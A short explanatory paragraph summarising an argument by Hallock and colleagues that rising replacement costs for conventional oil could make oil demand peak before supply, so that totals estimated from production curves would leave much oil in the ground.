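Hallock and colleagues argue that if demand for oil peaks before supply does, the rising cost of replacing cheap conventional oil will be one of the main reasons. High prices encourage people to buy electric cars and use less fuel. Depletion could then help end the growth of oil production while much of the oil stays in the ground, and a total estimated from the production curve would leave that oil out.
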